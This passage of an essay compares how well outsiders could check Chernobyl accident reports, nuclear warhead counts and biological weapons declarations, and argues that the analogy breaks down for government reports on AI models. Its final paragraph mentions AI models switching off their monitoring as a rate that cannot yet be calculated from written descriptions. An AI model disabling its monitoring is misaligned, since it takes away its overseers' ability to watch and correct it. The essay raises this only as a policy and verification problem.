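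Declarations can still help a suspicious rival, which can compare them with its own intelligence and ask why a military laboratory it has found was not declared. But governments also leave out laboratories by accident. Suppose that 1 per cent of governments are hiding a weapons programme and always leave out the laboratory involved, while 20 per cent of honest governments leave one out by mistake. The chance that a government with a missing laboratory is hiding a programme is then only about 5 per cent.

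Rivals can exploit omissions in a country's declarations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, citing supposed omissions from their declarations as evidence. Both countries denied the accusation, and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not agree on a finding.

### How the records compare

| | Chernobyl reports | Warhead counts | Biological declarations |
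|---|---|---|---|
| What a foreign reader could check | The physics, but not the operating rules | Deployed weapons, during treaty inspections, but not the total stockpile | Very little without intelligence or a visit |
| Main audiences | Foreign governments, nuclear industries, Soviet officials and citizens | Treaty members, rivals, voters | Other treaty members, and the public where governments publish |
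| Was a restricted version fuller? | Soviet leaders heard more about the design; the report sent to governments still left out the rod fault | Yes, Russia received inspections and thousands of notifications | Usually not, since restriction mainly limits who can read the same forms |

Restricting access to a document did not by itself make it more candid. Soviet officials expected to keep the Chernobyl report from the public and still omitted the design flaw in the reactor's control rods. The private nuclear exchange was more informative because it included inspections and applied to both countries.

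### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI changes much faster than warhead stockpiles. The American stockpile shrank by about 2 per cent between September 2017 and September 2023, so a rival that missed several years of figures lost little. The British institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every few months. Foreign analysts needed up to a year or so to identify the rod fault at Chernobyl, and the corrections about the operating rules took six years. A correction that late would probably concern an AI model that few people still used.

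Private companies develop most advanced AI models, whereas states owned the warheads and the Soviet reactors. State ownership did not ensure that information reached everyone who needed it. The IAEA advisers found that Chernobyl's operators did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad. But a reader who found an omission in the Soviet report could reasonably suspect that somebody in the government knew the missing fact, while an omission in an American report may mean only that an AI company never told the government.

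Nuclear reports use units that countries understand in the same way, apart from disputes over counting rules. AI tests have no such unit, because a model's failure rate depends on how each laboratory runs the test.

In 1986, foreign analysts could reconstruct much of the Chernobyl accident without visiting the reactor, because they understood the physics well enough to see that the Soviet explanation did not fit the data. No one can yet calculate from a written description how often an AI model will switch off its monitoring, so a rival that cannot run a secret model cannot check a government's report on it in this way, however much technical detail the government publishes.
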